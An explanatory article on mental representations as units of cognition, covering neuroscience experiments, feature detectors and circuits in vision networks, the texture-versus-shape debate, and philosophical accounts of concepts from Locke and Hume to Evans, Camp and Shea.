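# Separable mental representations as units of cognition: feature detectors, concepts and sub-concepts

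## What are representations, concepts and units?

A mental representation is an internal state that a thinker or machine uses to stand for something, such as a colour, a face or a kind of animal. According to many theories in philosophy and psychology, thinking consists largely of combining such states. Someone who can think about red cars and green apples can also think about a green car, because the representation of green can be separated from that of apples and combined with that of cars. A representation that can be recombined in this way is *separable*. A *unit* of cognition is a representation that theorists propose as a basic element from which the mind builds larger ones.

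Brains and artificial vision networks both contain candidate units of cognition, arranged in ordered stages. An artificial network is a program made of layers of simple numerical elements, or artificial neurons, whose connections training adjusts. The low-level stages, close to the input, contain detectors, which are cells or network components that respond selectively to one property, such as an edge at a certain tilt. Some states in the high-level stages, far from the input, track people, objects and kinds. Theorists disagree about which of these are units of thought and which only provide input to it. Networks are a convenient place to study the question because a researcher can read and change any number in them, and nobody can do the equivalent in a brain.

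### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its *content*, what that state stands for. On a road map, the printed lines are vehicles and the roads are their content.

One example in the brain is V5/MT, an area of the visual cortex in primates. Each small cluster of cells in it fires faster when something in its part of the visual field moves in one preferred direction, and slower when it moves the opposite way. The firing is the vehicle of a representation whose content is the direction of motion. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of experiments that stimulate the visual cortex, describes how Salzman and colleagues showed that monkeys use this firing. The monkeys watched a cloud of dots, only some of which moved together, and reported the overall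 direction with an eye movement. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters passed a current of 10 microamps into a cluster whose preferred direction they had measured. The monkeys then reported that direction more often, on easy displays as well as hard ones. Raising the current to 80 microamps removed this bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre also removed the bias, so the effect depended on stimulating that small group of cells, not just on putting current into the cortex.

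*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors in InceptionV1, an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into categories. These are neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. As the image slowly rotates, one neuron's response fades and the response of the neuron for the next orientation grows. The vehicle here is a neuron's level of activity, which is a number, and the content is a curve at the neuron's preferred orientation. Neurons in later layers that respond to circles and spirals use the curve detectors' activity as one would expect if it stood for a curve.

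Network researchers often say "feature" where a philosopher would say "representation", and they use the word both for the vehicle (the part of the network that does the representing) and for the content (what it represents). *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for people who study the insides of AI models, collects examples from *Zoom In*. In one place features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network. In another, neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", and heads are parts of dogs. This ambiguity confuses two research questions, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also points out. One is about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The other is about vehicles, such as which neurons do the representing and in which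 layer. A researcher can answer the second question and still be wrong about the first. It is clearer to keep "feature" for the thing inside the network and "property" for what it tracks.

### From information to use

Researchers also disagree about how much an internal state must do to count as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing views into three levels.

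At Level 1, *representations as information*, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This standard is easy to apply, but it leaves content badly underdetermined. For example, a cell in V1, the first cortical stage of vision, may respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. It carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture, and Level 1 gives no basis for choosing one of these as *the* content. Level 1 also doesn't allow a state to misrepresent anything. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the scene will reach left for a cup on the right, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's.

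Level 2, *representations as usable*, adds that the information should bear on the system's goals, have a format that a later stage could read, or both. Information can meet one condition without the other. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, which is useful to know, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. A rat in a maze may have a readable internal record of the texture of the walls, but this doesn't help it find the cheese. Researchers usually test for this level in the laboratory with *linear decoding*, in which they try to recover a property from a weighted sum of the recorded activity. They take success as a sign that the format is usable. Level 2 also allows for error. If a state's function is to signal faces, and it also responds to an electrical outlet that looks like a face, it has misrepresented the outlet. At Level 1, the same state would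 correctly represent "face or outlet".

At Level 3, *representations as used*, the state must affect behaviour or some other part of the system. Salzman's experiment is the model for this kind of evidence, but such experiments sometimes give negative results. Cicmil and Krug report a study by Uka and DeAngelis of V5/MT cells that also respond to depth. Some of these cells distinguished depths precisely enough to account for the monkeys' performance on a fine depth task, yet stimulating V5/MT shifted the monkeys' judgements only on a coarse depth task. The monkeys' brains apparently did not use the cells' depth information for the fine task.

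Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are not a ranking, and Level 3 has limits. It can leave unsettled what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still argue over whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 can also exclude states that matter for learning, such as a foreign phrase memorised by sound, which may not affect a person's behaviour until they learn what it means. Still, explaining thinking by its units requires something close to Level 3, because a state that nothing uses cannot be a unit of thought.

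The published evidence often stops short of that. At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. The answers varied, but nobody published at a higher level than they thought. The poll was informal, so it is weak evidence. In machine learning, the word "representation" is often used even more loosely. Williams and colleagues note that it can mean any pattern of activity in an intermediate layer, whether or not the pattern has a clear content. A claim that a network "represents" something may therefore have very little evidence behind it.

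### Activations and directions

The vehicles in a network are numbers. When a network processes an image, each neuron in a layer takes a value, its *activation*, and these values form a list. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but a layer with only three might produce the list (3, 0, 4) for one image. One can think of this list as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, or as an arrow from zero to that point.

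A *direction* in this space is a second list, with one weight for each neuron. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on that neuron. Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and defined them as directions partly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

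The *dot product* measures how well an activation list matches a direction. One multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1:

(3, 0, 4) · (0.6, 0, 0.8) = 1.8 + 0 + 3.2 = 5

No list of the same length could score higher, because these two arrows point exactly the same way. A picture that produced (0, 5, 0), an equally long arrow at right angles to the direction, would score 0. The dot product is the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends on both how closely the arrows align and how strong the activity is. For example, the list (10, 0, 0) points well away from the direction but still scores 6 because its arrow is long.

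Each neuron in the next layer computes much the same sum as a linear decoder. It multiplies the activations it receives by its incoming weights and adds the results, and in InceptionV1 it then outputs zero if the total is negative. If a property lies along a direction, the next layer can therefore pick it up in a single step. This is a major reason to treat linear decoding as a test of whether information is in a usable format.

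Changing what a layer holds is just as simple. Adding twice the direction above to any activation list raises the list's match with that direction by exactly 2. The effect on the list's match with another direction depends on the dot product of the two directions. If the dot product is 0, the other match doesn't change, and if it is 0.1, the other match rises by 0.2. Many researchers now suspect that networks store properties along directions that are nearly at right angles. This arrangement, called *superposition*, lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons, though with a little cross-talk between them.

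### Three tests of separability

"Separable" can mean at least three things. A representation has *stability across contexts* if the same vehicle keeps the same content when the surroundings change. For example, a cell for leftward motion would respond to dots, cars and birds moving left. A representation has *free recombination* if it can combine with any suitable partner, including in combinations the system has never encountered. It has *independent changeability* if it can be changed without changing other representations.

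A network may fail to combine two inputs in new ways even when each input can be changed independently. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a single blurred spot at a given place in a square image. Separate neurons received the horizontal position x and the vertical position y, so either could be changed without affecting the other. In training, the networks saw every value of x and every value of y, but none of the pairs that would put the spot in a block at the centre. When given one of those pairs, the networks drew several spots. They had in effect memorised the training images and were overlaying some that had the right x on others that had the right y.

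Liang and colleagues followed the activations through the layers and found that the later layers had mixed x and y together again. New combinations worked once they forced the network, through its architecture or specially chosen training images, to turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels. This is a toy task, but it shows that anyone who calls a representation separable has to specify the stage of processing. The failure is not limited to spots. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) treats properties that interact as the hard case, where models can represent the properties separately and still fail on new combinations of them.

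Properties that can be read out separately cannot always be controlled separately either. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter. They searched two small language models for features that tracked each property, chiefly with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned items. Most of the features they found predicted only one of the four properties. They then turned up the best feature for each property and measured the effect on the others. Their selectivity score divides the shift in the intended property by the summed shifts in the unrelated ones, and the averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across their setups. The combined side effects usually outweighed the intended effect, though a few features were more selective.

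The features hardly interfered with one another. Turning up two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But each feature on its own affected several properties by the time its effect reached the output. The evidence is limited to four properties and machine-generated sentences, and larger models may behave differently. Still, it is enough to show that even if a feature tracks only tense, we can't assume that changing it will change only tense.

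### Locke, Hume and the marble globe

The view that the mind has separable parts is much older than neural networks. In *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke held that experience supplies the mind with *simple ideas*, each a single uniform appearance with no distinguishable parts. He thought the coldness and hardness of a piece of ice were as distinct in the mind as the smell and whiteness of a lily, even though a person feels both in the ice at the same time. According to Locke, the mind can repeat, compare and combine these units almost without limit, but it cannot invent a new one or destroy one it already has.

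In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume kept the division between simple and complex ideas. His example was an apple, whose colour, taste and smell come united but can easily be told apart. A little later in the *Treatise* he stated a stronger principle, that "whatever objects are distinguishable are separable by the thought and imagination", and that the converse is also true. Part of his evidence was that the imagination can separate ideas and recombine them into things not found in nature, such as winged horses and fiery dragons.

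Hume held that we can separate in thought whatever we can distinguish, but he saw that a globe of white marble seems to be a counterexample. We seem to distinguish its colour from its shape, yet nobody can imagine the whiteness without a shape or the roundness without a colour. Baxter (2011), in *Hume, Distinctions of Reason, and Differential Resemblance*, explains that because the colour and the shape are inseparable, they are for Hume the same thing. Hume explained the apparent difference by comparison. The white globe resembles a black globe in one way and a white cube in another. When we attend to its shape, we think of the whole white globe while keeping in mind its resemblance to the black one. Hume called this a "distinction of reason", a term he took from the scholastics.

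The globe poses much less difficulty under the three tests, because none of them requires that a property can stand alone, which is what Hume means by "separable". Colour and shape cannot appear alone in the imagination, but they can vary independently, and the black globe and the white cube are the recombinations needed to show this. A network could represent colour and shape along separate directions even if it never represented a value for one without a value for the other.

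Hume's alternative is still worth taking seriously, because a mind that stored only whole objects but compared them well might appear to have separate representations of colour and shape. In a note to the same discussion, Hume observed that blue and green are more alike than blue and scarlet, although all three are simple and so have no common part. He also conceded that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade, which Locke's fixed stock of simple ideas does not allow. He thought this case too unusual to matter, but the two examples suggest that simple ideas can have places in an ordered range, and that likeness between two representations is poor evidence of a shared component. Similarity between two lists of activations is also poor evidence of a shared component, unless the system uses what the lists have in common.

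The word "concept" is now used almost as broadly as Hume used "idea", which covered both a shade of blue and the thought of a government. In the strict sense, a concept is an element of thought that can be recombined with others, and philosophers dispute what a representation must do to qualify as one. In the loose sense, a concept is any nameable property that a system tracks. Mueller and colleagues use the loose sense when they count past tense as a concept.

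## How do edge and texture detectors work, and how are higher detectors built from them?

Researchers understand the lowest-level candidate units best. An edge detector only compares the brightness of neighbouring points, so anyone can calculate its response by hand. Repeating a few similar operations on its output produces detectors for textures, corners, curves and eventually cars.

### Simple and complex cells

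In 1958 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They showed the animals small light and dark spots, but the cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this period, recounts how they then slid a glass slide with a black dot into the ophthalmoscope, the instrument that projected images into the cat's eye. Hubel said "the cell went off like a machine gun". It had responded to the faint shadow cast by the moving edge of the slide, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow had a particular tilt.

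Hubel and Wiesel then distinguished two types of cell by their *receptive field*, the region of the scene where light affects a cell's firing. A *simple cell's* receptive field has separate ON regions, where light raises the firing rate, and OFF regions, where light lowers it. According to *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (2021), researchers can predict a simple cell's response to a new image by adding up the light in the ON regions and subtracting the light in the OFF regions. *Complex cells* also respond to edges at one tilt, but no such sum predicts their responses, and they keep firing when the edge moves a little.

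Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a wiring scheme, which *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* (2022) turns into a working program. Cells in the relay station between eye and cortex respond to small spots. If several of them have receptive fields along a line and all feed one cortical cell, that cell, called a simple cell, will respond best to a line or edge with the same tilt. A complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same tilt but have slightly different positions. It fires whenever any of them does, so unlike them, it tolerates shifts in position.

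### An edge filter worked by hand

An artificial network computes the simple cell's sum with a *filter*, a small grid of weights applied to one patch of the image at a time. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have (−1, 0, 1) in every row, with pixel brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output is the dot product of the nine weights and the nine pixels beneath them.

| Patch | Each row of pixels | Sum for one row | Output |
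|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge, dark to light | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Edge of contrast 0.4 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Uniform grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp edge, light to dark | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | −3 |

The filter's left column acts as an OFF region and its right column as an ON region. Their responses cancel on the uniform patch. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models* (2025) lists the same balance between regions in diffuse light as one of Hubel and Wiesel's criteria for a simple cell.

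As with any dot product, a stronger input can make up for a poorer fit, so the output of 1.2 is ambiguous. A vertical edge of contrast 0.4 produces it, and so does a diagonal edge of contrast 0.6, which fits the filter less well. The diagonal patch has rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.6, 0.6), which contribute 0, 0.6 and 0.6.

A later stage can resolve this by comparing the outputs of different filters. Turning the filter on its side gives a second filter, with rows (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which compares the bottom of the patch with the top. This second filter gives 0 on the faint vertical edge and 1.2 on the diagonal one. The ratio of the two filters' outputs depends on the edge's tilt, and their overall size depends on its contrast. The original filter's output therefore identifies a vertical edge only in combination with the outputs of its neighbours, although it is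 convenient to call the filter a vertical-edge detector.

### Pooling

A convolutional network, such as InceptionV1, applies the same filter at every position in the image. Suppose every row of a small image reads 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. As the filter moves from left to right, its outputs are 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, they become 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 0. *Pooling* replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with one number, often the largest. The largest output is 3 for both images, so the pooled output is the same wherever the edge lies within the group. Later layers therefore cannot recover the edge's position within the group from this number.

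Many complex cells also respond the same way whichever side of the edge is lighter. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compares the workings of image networks with the *energy model* of 1985, in which a complex cell adds up the squared outputs of a few filters that share a tilt but have their light and dark bands in different places. Squaring turns both 3 and −3 into 9, so the total doesn't depend on the direction of the contrast. InceptionV1 reaches much the same result without squaring. Its first-layer edge filters tend to come in pairs with opposite weights, and some second-layer neurons have positive weights from both members of a pair. One of the two is active whichever side is lighter.

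A network has to acquire tolerance to position, and its early layers may lack it. A vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional network, cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a feature in the first layer of one such network that responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits neatly inside one patch. Five layers later, another feature responds to the foreheads of many animals, even though they vary widely in appearance.

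### Textures, corners and curves

A texture detector averages filter responses over a wider area instead of taking the largest one. Vertical stripes produce strong responses from the vertical-edge filter all over the area, gravel produces moderate responses from filters at every tilt, and a smooth wall produces almost none. Negative outputs have to be set to zero before averaging, or they can cancel the positive ones. For stripes whose pixel values repeat 0, 0, 1, 1, the filter's outputs are −3, 3, 3, −3, which average to 0, the same as for a blank wall. Setting the negative outputs to zero first gives an average of 1.5. The average doesn't depend on where in the area each edge lies, so it suits properties like furriness, where the exact position of each hair doesn't matter.

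Corner and curve detectors keep the positions that a texture detector discards. A simple corner detector might add the output of a vertical-edge filter to that of a horizontal-edge filter just beside it, subtract 4, and output zero if the result is negative. Two sharp edges give 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Either edge alone gives 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes 0, so the detector needs both. But two edges of contrast 0.6 give 1.8 + 1.8 − 4 = −0.4, which also becomes 0. Because the edge filters' outputs mix contrast with fit, the corner detector misses a well-formed corner that is faint. A curve detector similarly combines a string of edge detectors, each tilted slightly further than the last.

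### Circuits in a trained network

Researchers have to find out whether training produces these arrangements, because nobody designs them by hand in a modern network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, traces the modern work to a 2014 study in which Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. In 2020 Olah and colleagues went further and read the weights that connect one layer of InceptionV1 to the next.

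They found that the curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one. When the two have similar orientations, the large positive weights form a curve, so the later detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The curve detectors in turn feed detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

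Olah and colleagues also traced circuits for whole objects. A car detector in a middle layer has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and from wheel detectors in the lower part. For dogs, the network has separate series of detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. The two series inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to respond to both poses, much as complex cells respond to an edge at different positions. Another circuit uses texture to find shape, through neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a common sign of an object in front of a blurred background. Later boundary detectors take input from these neurons.

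A researcher who infers an algorithm from a network's weights may notice the large weights that fit their explanation and ignore the rest. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the proposed curve-detection algorithm more strictly. They set all the weights of a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, then compared its responses with InceptionV1's on synthetic curves. The responses were similar across a range of sizes and orientations. This is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but it doesn't show what the many small weights in InceptionV1 contribute.

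Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several convolutional networks but described their evidence for circuits shared across networks as anecdotal. The 2025 study of vision transformers provides much better evidence. Human annotators labelled about 6,600 features from every layer of three models, ranging from colours and lines in the early layers to objects in the late ones. The study used sparse autoencoders to extract these features because individual neurons in vision transformers are often hard to interpret. In one circuit, which closely resembled InceptionV1's, colour-contrast features fed a line detector, line detectors fed a curve detector, and lines and curves together fed a more complex curve detector. Finding such similar circuits in such different designs suggests that the sequence depends more on images, or on training on them, than on the details of one network.

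InceptionV1's curve neurons leave gaps between the orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features, which fill several of those gaps. Fel and colleagues then asked why there should be a fixed number of curve detectors. Their method rewrites activations as a sum of a few small groups of directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses single directions. One group was active for curves at every orientation, and its activations formed a closed loop, with each point representing an orientation. On this account, each neuron or autoencoder feature covers part of one continuous representation rather than being a separate detector, and the number of parts depends on the method used to find them.

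The loop also explains why some families of curve neurons repeat after half a turn instead of a full one, as Olah and colleagues had noticed. Fel and colleagues broke the loop down into regular waves. A wave that repeats once per full turn accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, one that repeats twice for 18 per cent, and one that repeats three times for 12 per cent. A neuron that draws on the second wave cannot distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees. This doesn't undermine the finding that lines feed curves, but it means that counting curve detectors is a poor way to count the network's units.

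### Counting detectors by layer

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, and researchers choose which ones to trace. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, offered a way to score every neuron in a layer automatically. They assembled some 63,000 images in which people had marked examples of 1,197 properties, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they found the level of activity that it exceeds only 0.5 per cent of the time, and marked the image regions where it did so. They then measured how well these regions matched the human markings for each property:

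overlap score = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

If a neuron's region and the region marked "dog" each cover 100 pixels and share 20 of them, the score is 20 ÷ 180, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching property if the score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size exceed it by sharing 8 per cent of their area. Most of the example detectors on their project page, for things such as houses, dogs and trains, score between 0.09 and 0.29.

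By this standard, according to Subhaditya Mukherjee's reading notes on the paper, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers of the networks, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, 81 of the 256 neurons in the fifth layer counted as object detectors, though for only 40 different objects. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by the same group, followed a network through training and found that object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Neurons in the fifth layer did not start as texture detectors and later become object detectors.

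The method can only find properties that someone has labelled. In InceptionV1, for example, it matched one neuron in an early layer to cats, but closer inspection suggested that the neuron responds to left-pointing whiskers. The method also considers only a neuron's strongest responses, and only one neuron at a time. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) used the same images but located each property with a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. The combinations did better on average than the best single neuron, and up to four times better for some colours. The number of single-neuron detectors in a layer may therefore be a poor measure of how much the layer represents.

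The hand-labelled transformer features confirm the overall trend from simple properties to objects, but people found the features in the middle layers harder to interpret than those in the early or late layers. Some of the middle-layer features represented things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, which a list of colours, textures and objects would not include.

### Texture or shape?

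In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a technique called style transfer to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. People mostly named the shape, but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly named the texture. A network whose late layers detect objects by combining parts in the right positions should depend heavily on shape, so many researchers concluded that these convolutional networks detect textures and only seem to recognise objects.

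This conclusion has not held up well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies several problems with the experiment. The supposed textures included colours and bits of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, which gave them an advantage in networks that add up local evidence from across the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

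Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. Using a 6-by-6 grid also broke up smaller local shapes. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that each kept.

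| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

When ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had only basic training, its performance fell far more when local shape was disrupted than when texture was lost. Modern training greatly reduced this difference without changing the architecture. The same architecture relied more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained it on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when they trained it on medical images.

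The smoothing filter leaves about half of the fine detail in place, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't mean that the network can do without texture. Shuffling squares also creates false edges where they meet, and a network may be more sensitive to these than a person is. Comparing ResNet-50's two training methods is safer than comparing shape with texture, because both versions were given the same damaged images.

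Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find further faults in the 2019 test. Its score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right therefore scores the same as one that gets 80 and 20. The test also limited the networks to a few categories. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all the categories they had been trained on, the networks' top answer matched the shape for only 4 per cent of the images, the texture for 21 per cent, and neither for the rest.

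Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with separate images for shape and texture. They defined texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, in either the whole outline or a distinctive part. ResNet-50's texture bias on this test was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. The exact figure depends partly on their choice of ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones were better at using both shape and texture.

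Much of the dispute is over how to classify small arrangements of edges that fall between a texture and an outline, such as the corner of an eye or the rim of a wheel. Many of these counted as texture in the 2019 images but count as shape in both of the newer studies. Older convolutional networks seem to have depended most on these arrangements. That fits the circuits in InceptionV1, where many of the features between edges and objects are curves and parts. But a network that keeps 83 per cent of its accuracy when an image is cut into nine pieces and shuffled can't depend very much on how the parts fit together.

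### What "built from" means

A circle detector is built from curve detectors in the sense that it computes its activity from theirs, but it does not contain them. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a single number. Suppose a car detector adds the activity of a window detector to that of a wheel detector. Activities of 2 and 1 give the same total as activities of 1 and 2, so a later layer that receives only the total cannot recover the two activities. Vision transformers do carry many early features forward alongside the new one, because each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it, but the new feature still does not contain the earlier ones.

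A detector's inputs need not be parts of what it responds to, either. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to black-and-white images, and nearly all of its large weights are negative connections from colour detectors, so it can respond when they are inactive. Any account that names only a few inputs will also leave others out. Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of small connections to the curve detectors. In the transformer study, switching off a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activity of its features in later layers by about 55 per cent on average, compared with 36 per cent in circuits of randomly chosen features, so a good deal of the later features' input came from elsewhere.

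The same study shows that a detector can draw on features that are not parts of the object it detects. In one transformer, the feature for freight cars draws on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is not part of a freight car, but freight cars in ImageNet photographs often have it. The experimenters switched off a misleading feature of this kind for each of seven categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent, and the network got better at distinguishing images with only the misleading cue from images of the real object. Its score on that task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without graffiti, the freight-car detector still detected the same thing, slightly better than before, whereas removing "green" from the thought of a green car leaves a different thought, about a car of any colour.

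## What must a representation do to count as a concept?

Most philosophers treat free recombination as the mark of a concept, but they disagree about how much of it a thinker needs and what else to require. Many psychologists instead use "concept" to mean what a person knows about a kind of thing, such as dogs.

### Recombination

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the standard account of how concepts recombine in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his *Generality Constraint*, a thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". If you can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is angry, you can also think that Anna is angry and that Ben is tall, whether or not you believe it. Ten individuals and ten properties give a hundred possible thoughts.

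Evans wanted to know what it means for a thought to have parts. Suppose a creature could think that Anna is tall, but could think nothing else about Anna and could not think that anyone else is tall. A single "tall Anna" signal would explain everything the creature did, so we would have no reason to split its state into a part for Anna and a part for tallness. The split is justified only if the creature uses the same ability to think of Anna in other thoughts about her.

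Human thought may not be fully general either. "Julius Caesar is a prime number" combines two familiar concepts, but it's unclear whether anyone can think it or only say it. Evans therefore limited the constraint to combinations that make sense. But a system that represents only a very narrow subject can still meet this weaker constraint. *Concepts as plug & play devices* (Shea, 2022) describes the brain's map of space, which uses *place cells* that each fire when an animal is at one location. The map can represent spatial relations between places, but not that one place has higher rents than another. If comparing rents "makes no sense" for items on this map, the map meets the weaker constraint.

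Shea's version avoids this because it depends on why a combination is missing. The visual system can attach a colour or a shape to an object it is tracking, but probably not a personality type, because of the way it represents objects. Conceptual thought has no such restriction on subject matter, so we can easily think of a violent, introverted, five-foot-tall pianist. Shea argues that if there are thoughts we can't think, the way we represent the concepts is not what stops us. This seems the right fix, but it makes the constraint harder to test, because an experimenter who finds a missing combination also has to find out why it is missing.

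### Thinking without a prompt

In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp requires less recombination but adds a second condition. A thinker has to be able to entertain many, but not all, of the thoughts that recombination would produce, and to do so without directly confronting the situations they represent. This second condition, *stimulus-independence*, matters because a creature that only represents what is in front of it has little use for making its own combinations, since its surroundings determine which combinations it represents. Being able to think about a river when it is nowhere near one, for example, lets a creature plan how to cross it. Camp meant her account as a compromise between cognitive scientists, many of whom think reusable representations are enough for concepts, and philosophers who think concepts require language.

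Camp's honeybee example shows that a representation can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. A bee that has found food performs a waggle dance in the hive. The angle of the dance indicates the food's direction, and its length indicates the distance. Any direction can go with any distance, so these representations recombine over a wide range. By Camp's standard, having such reusable parts is not enough to make them concepts, because what a bee represents depends on its having found food or followed another bee's dance. The representations also fail Evans's constraint in its unrestricted form, since they combine only with one another.

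*Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations* (Wray, Klein and colleagues, 2008) found that bees do not ignore dances for food in the middle of a lake. An older experiment had suggested that they do, as if they had checked the location against a map and found it implausible. Better evidence for a map came from *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers* (2023). Wang, Chen and colleagues caught bees that were leaving the hive after following a dance, released them at distant sites and tracked them by radar. If the dance gave only a flying instruction, such as "300 metres east", the bees should have searched 300 metres east of wherever they were released. Instead, their searches were biased towards the food's true location.

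This result makes it less clear what stimulus-independence requires. The released bees were representing a place they could not see, and approaching it from a starting point unrelated to the dance. They count as stimulus-dependent only if the dance is the relevant stimulus, but then much human thought would be stimulus-dependent too, since it also begins with someone else's message. The difference between bees and people seems to be one of degree. A person who hears about some flowers can think about them again next week, or wonder whether they would grow at home. Camp doesn't specify how much of this is enough to count as "many".

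Other animals fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes birds that recover food from thousands of hiding places. They choose which to visit based on the location, the quality of the food, how fast it spoils and whether another bird watched them hide it.

### Deliberation and the systems it draws on

For Shea, a representation is a concept only if it can serve as a recombinable part of deliberate, conscious thought. This kind of thinking is slow and step-by-step, and it depends on *working memory*, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which sets out this view, gives an example of a category that doesn't qualify. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, so their hearing sorts sounds into categories. But they can do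 this without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberation, so on Shea's view the category is not a concept.

The main argument for this account is that it explains what concepts are useful for. The brain has special-purpose systems for tasks such as moving, navigating and judging other people's moods, and these hold a lot of information that we can't put into words. In one series of experiments that Shea cites, people had to predict when water would spill from a tilted glass. Those who tried to reason it out usually got it wrong, but those who imagined tilting the glass got it right. Thinking "what if I tilt this glass?" let them use information in their motor system that they couldn't get by reasoning alone.

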